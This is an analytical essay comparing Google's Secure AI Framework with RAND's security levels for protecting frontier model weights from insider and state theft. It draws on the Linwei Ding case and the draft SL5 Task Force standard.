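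Level 2+ fits the Ding case much better than SAIF's six elements. A specialist team might have connected his long stay in China, his uploads and his appearances before investors. Background checks would probably have helped less, because Google hired Ding three years before his first upload, and a check then would have been too early to find the job offer from Rongshu. A company would have to repeat the checks, or look for undeclared outside work, to catch someone whose circumstances change.

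However, a team of this kind has to notice something first, and Google already had analysts looking at employees' activity. This case makes Rohin Shah's 2024 statement that the company had an insider threat programme less reassuring, because the existence of a programme doesn't show how quickly it finds a thief.

The controls most likely to have prevented the copying, rather than detected it, belong to level 3. They would be awkward to apply to the documents Ding copied, because engineers need to read design documents every day and asking a colleague to approve each one would slow everybody down. They are better suited to weights, since few people need the raw file. The difficulty of protecting Google's chip designs therefore isn't a good reason to accept similar protection for its weights.

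### Weight theft and undetected theft

Neither case is a confirmed theft of frontier model weights. RAND's 2024 count of leaked models included none from Google, and in 2025 Google's threat analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups they track.

Ding's case shows how much can be missing from such a record. A count of Google's known insider thefts in the summer of 2023 would have left out the more than 1,000 files Ding had already taken. Google found them after he made a second series of uploads and promoted his new company at a public investor event. A more careful thief would have done neither, and an intelligence service could use stolen weights on its own computers without Google seeing anything unusual.

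The cases are also a poor test of Google's current policies. Aurora came more than 13 years before SAIF, and Ding's first series of uploads ended the month before SAIF launched. SAIF was six months old when Google caught the December 2023 upload within days, but that doesn't show that the framework had improved Google's monitoring, because Ding was uploading from China to a different account, which may have been easier to spot. DeepMind didn't recommend the 2+ measures until April 2026, so neither theft tested whether they would stop an insider who wanted a copy of Gemini.

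## The Secure AI Framework measured against state attackers

Linwei Ding used a laptop and a notes app to get more than 1,000 files past Google's monitoring. An intelligence service has far more people, money and patience than he had. SAIF covers model theft, but its recommendations may still be too weak for a company trying to keep its weights from such a service.

### SAIF's controls beside RAND's measures

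Google maps three controls to Model Exfiltration by name. It also applies its assurance and governance controls, such as red-teaming, to every risk, so the table below considers them too. "Specified" would mean Google describes a measure precisely enough for an outsider to check it. "General terms" means Google mentions the subject without saying how much is enough. Each RAND level includes the levels below it.

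| Measure | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Approval by several people for sensitive actions | Delayed review of actions, with logs protected in hardware | No back-up way to recover lost keys | General terms: "minimize internal access" |
| Limits on copying weights | Use only through interfaces that make copying harder | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Rules that stop even approved staff from taking out large amounts | General terms: access controls and an inventory |
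| Isolation of weights | Dedicated devices | Isolated storage | A completely separate network, except for models in public use | Absent |
| Confidential computing | Not listed | Required when available | As SL4 | Absent |
| Hardware supply chain | Security-minded purchasing | Audits of the code in devices | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | General terms: "secure-by-default" hardware |
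| Physical security | Guarded or locked data centres, with sweeps for intruders and devices | More guards, with no devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone who enters | General terms, and only outside the list of controls |
| Personnel vetting | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests for staff, and vetting of investors | Protection equal to that for top-secret American intelligence | Absent |
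| Outside testing | Elite external red team with access to designs and code | Attempts to steal the weights, by testers who know intelligence agencies | Active searches for unknown flaws | Absent |

Google mentions four of the eight only in general terms and leaves out the other four. The inventory is the most precise of its three controls, because an outsider can check whether a list of models is complete. But RAND already expects a company to track copies of its weights at SL2. Google also recommends "self-driven" attacks on an organisation's own systems. A company could hire outsiders for these, but Google doesn't ask it to. RAND requires external reviews from SL2.

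Only some of these gaps are specific to state attackers. RAND generally assigned each measure to the lowest security level at which attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. Isolated storage and confidential computing first appear at SL4, so a framework for ordinary companies could reasonably omit them. External reviews and insider programmes appear at SL2 and SL3, so omitting them also weakens protection against criminals and dishonest employees.

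The comparison is a little unfair to SAIF. RAND wrote only about the theft of weights, while Google covered 15 risks, including poisoned training data. The Coalition for Secure AI has added a control for isolation and confidential computing to its version of the Risk Map, and applies it to model exfiltration. Counting this control would move two rows from "absent" to "general terms", though Google's own list doesn't include it.

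The general wording probably matters more than the gaps. RAND, for example, includes zero trust, the principle that Google's BeyondCorp made famous, at every level from SL1 to SL4. Each level asks for a higher grade on a scale published by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency: "Traditional", "Initial", "Advanced" and then "Optimal". A company that adopts zero trust could therefore be at any of the four levels, and so could a company that "minimizes" access to its weights.

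### The argument against SAIF, premise by premise

The case that SAIF doesn't deal with state attackers goes like this:

1. Google names model theft as a risk.
2. It doesn't set a class of attacker that the controls should stop.
3. The controls are general good practice.
4. General good practice doesn't stop states.
5. Therefore SAIF does not by itself address theft by states.

The texts plainly support the first premise. They also suggest that SAIF's main problem is that it doesn't specify which attackers a system must withstand, rather than the usual complaint that it is mainly about application security. Google's 2023 guide lists seven security concerns that SAIF addresses, and "Application / product security" is one of them, alongside access management, networks, supply chains and others. A framework devoted entirely to infrastructure would face the same argument if it didn't specify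 the attackers.

In the Secure AI Framework's entry on exfiltration, Google mentions insiders, as well as outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. This describes how a thief gets in but not what resources the thief has, so it covers both a teenager with a stolen password and an intelligence service.

RAND observed that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. It thought this reasonable where an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its security has broad consequences for society. SAIF follows the general trend away from fixed levels. Google tells organisations to "inventory, measure, and monitor" the risk that remains after they have applied the controls, and lets them decide how much is acceptable.

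The third premise should be that good practice is *enough* to satisfy the controls, since nothing in SAIF stops a company from going further. A company could minimise access until only a handful of supervised people could reach the weights. Google described SAIF as "inspired by security best practices", and the three controls for theft are much what a bank would apply to its customer records. OASIS Open says the Risk Map deals with weaknesses that traditional software security often misses, which is fair for prompt injection but much less so for theft.

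The main evidence for the fourth premise is RAND's description of SL2, a level meant to stop individual professional hackers. SL2 consists mainly of security fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, applied everywhere. RAND also wrote in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". It cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt the country's critical infrastructure, and inferred that the security requirements for those sectors aren't sufficient against states.

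Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, but this doesn't help SAIF's case much, because a company could satisfy SAIF's three controls for theft without SL3's copy-resistant interfaces or elite outside red team.

Amending the third premise slightly changes the conclusion, which is now that following SAIF doesn't show whether a company could stop a state. The basics are still necessary. RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" among its experts that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important. These foundations let a security team control its systems and add stronger measures later, and SAIF helps companies build them.

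### The framework's general audience

The most natural defence of SAIF is that Google wrote it for organisations in general. Chuvakin and Stone call it an "umbrella framework" whose parts correspond to those of more detailed guidelines, such as the British government's, and a framework of that kind doesn't have to contain every measure. They also advise organisations to build threat models, and a frontier developer that did this properly would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

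This explains the omission well, but the more specific advice can still mislead a frontier developer. Chuvakin and Stone compare a chatbot that helps new employees with one that is open to the internet, and conclude that prompt injection is a greater risk for the public one. Exposure to users is a sensible guide to the risk of prompt injection but a poor guide to the risk of weight theft, because a developer's most valuable model may be one that only its own researchers can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the security of frontier companies doesn't match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models.

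Google has also recommended that organisations "shift focus from protecting the model to sanitizing the supply chain", arguing that a model is only as secure as its data. A retailer that uses Gemini through Google Cloud can follow this advice safely because Google guards the weights. It would be bad advice for Google itself, since clean training data doesn't stop someone from copying the finished model.

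A general framework can also include stricter rules for the few organisations that need them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, took this approach in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in draft in March 2026. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, an American government catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use, and lists only the additional requirements for SL5. Google could write a similar supplement to SAIF for frontier developers without making the framework harder for a company installing its first chatbot.

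### Google's own infrastructure

Google's own defences may well be stronger than anything it asks of SAIF's readers. Google Cloud says that the company's foundation models have "extensive access controls to prevent unauthorized copying or reading", along with state-of-the-art detection of unauthorised actions. Curry and Beanish list physically secure data centres, servers that Google designs itself, its own Titan security chips and a stripped-down operating system. For the hardware supply chain, RAND's SL5 calls for equipment from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. Google has an advantage over most developers here because it designs its own AI chips, but that doesn't by itself give it control of the factories that make them.

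Some of the products Google sells resemble RAND's higher measures. Access Approval lets a customer require Google's staff to get permission before they touch the customer's data, a form of multi-party approval. Binary Authorization allows only software signed by a trusted authority to run. If Google uses equivalents of these for Gemini's weights, it has gone well beyond SAIF's wording.

It is hard to know how well this protects Google against a state attacker. RAND wrote that at SL4 a company can no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and has to build the key protections into hardware. Neither product description shows whether Google has done this for its own models.

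The defence is also about Google rather than SAIF. Another developer doesn't get Google's data centres or security chips by following the framework. It can rent them, but it still has to choose and configure the optional protections and trust Google.

### The levels in the Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework supplies much of what SAIF lacks by setting the class of attacker to defend against for each dangerous capability. Google then uses SAIF and its common infrastructure to provide the protection. Together, the two documents address theft by states, at least as a goal, for models that can automate AI research.

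In the 20 months between SAIF's launch and version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, neither framework specified which attackers a particular model had to withstand.

The security level Google recommends for models that could automate AI research may also be too low. Google recommends level 4, but the SL5 Task Force gives "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use case for level 5, which is meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations. The task force seems right about the likely attacker, because a government that thought a stolen model could put its AI programme years ahead would have strong reason to make the theft a top priority. Google could answer that it makes little sense to recommend a level nobody can yet reach, but recommending level 4 for now, with a plan for level 5, would be clearer.

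### Secrecy about defences

RAND acknowledges that publishing detailed defences could help an attacker. It wrote that companies have information about their security that they can't responsibly share. Its SL4 benchmark includes designating details of the weight security system as sensitive.

This is a reason to withhold network diagrams or monitoring settings, but not the class of attacker, which Google already publishes through the levels in the Frontier Safety Framework.

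There is also much useful detail between these two extremes. RAND published long lists of measures. The draft SL5 standard goes further and describes network layouts, rules for entering rooms and the weaknesses of current chips. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Phil Venables, who helped write SAIF's launch announcement and had since left Google. They may not endorse everything in it, but senior security staff were evidently willing to help with a public document of this kind.

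### What SL4 and SL5 would take

Criticising SAIF for not stopping states would be unreasonable if nobody could stop them. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but it avoided listing measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Since then, much of the public work on reaching SL5 has come from the SL5 Task Force. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the task force as around 40 people who wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100 people, including engineers from frontier laboratories, and the target was 2028 or 2029.

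The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on work they have to start years ahead, such as construction, hardware and building a vetting programme.

Suppose a researcher at a laboratory that follows the draft wants to fine-tune a protected model. The researcher works on a network with no outside connection. The weights are in a "Weight Enclave", a smaller zone of that network contained in a single building. The researcher's code must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run there. Results can leave the enclave only through a link whose capacity is physically limited. Anything too large for the link must travel on encrypted physical media.

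Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they can't be there alone.

These rules would change how laboratories train models. Developers increasingly want to spread training across several sites, but the copies of the model at each site have to exchange large updates. According to the draft, this may be infeasible under its limits. One speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day using physical media.

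Other problems don't have a known solution yet:

- **People.** The draft's vetting scheme is meant to be the strongest a private company can manage. Whether that is enough without government help, such as the national programme Nevo proposed, is an open question.
- **Chips.** On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the isolation of memory depends on the computer's main processor, whereas the draft wants the AI chip to control it. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for. New security features take years to design into a chip.
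- **Training data.** A laboratory has to bring in outside data, which could contain hidden attacks. Nobody can yet detect these reliably when the attacker is sophisticated.

The design is also meant for models that a laboratory uses internally. A model with millions of customers needs an internet connection, and RAND wrote that companies needed more research before they could serve such a model at SL5. Google could therefore protect an unreleased research model this way some time before it could protect Gemini.

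SL4 looks closer. In mid-2024 RAND described confidential computing, one of SL4's main components, as feasible in the near term but not ready for production. By December 2025 Google Cloud was offering it to customers on machines with NVIDIA's H100 chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have also worked out how it could protect both the user's data and the model while the model answers questions. The gaps in current chips matter less at SL4 because RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available". The remaining work is mostly expensive engineering, such as rebuilding data centres around isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data.

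A state that couldn't steal a laboratory's weights might instead steal secrets that would help it train a comparable model. The draft SL5 standard also covers research and software of this kind. In its 2026 report on the subject, RAND points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it much harder to contain than a weights file.

No public outside assessment seems to put any developer at SL4 or SL5 today. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The summary is too vague, and probably too old, to be used to rank companies now.

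Even if the task force succeeds, it may do so too late. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only a year or two from building its successors autonomously. If those forecasts are right and SL5 becomes available in 2029, laboratories will have the models that most need SL5 protection before they can provide it.
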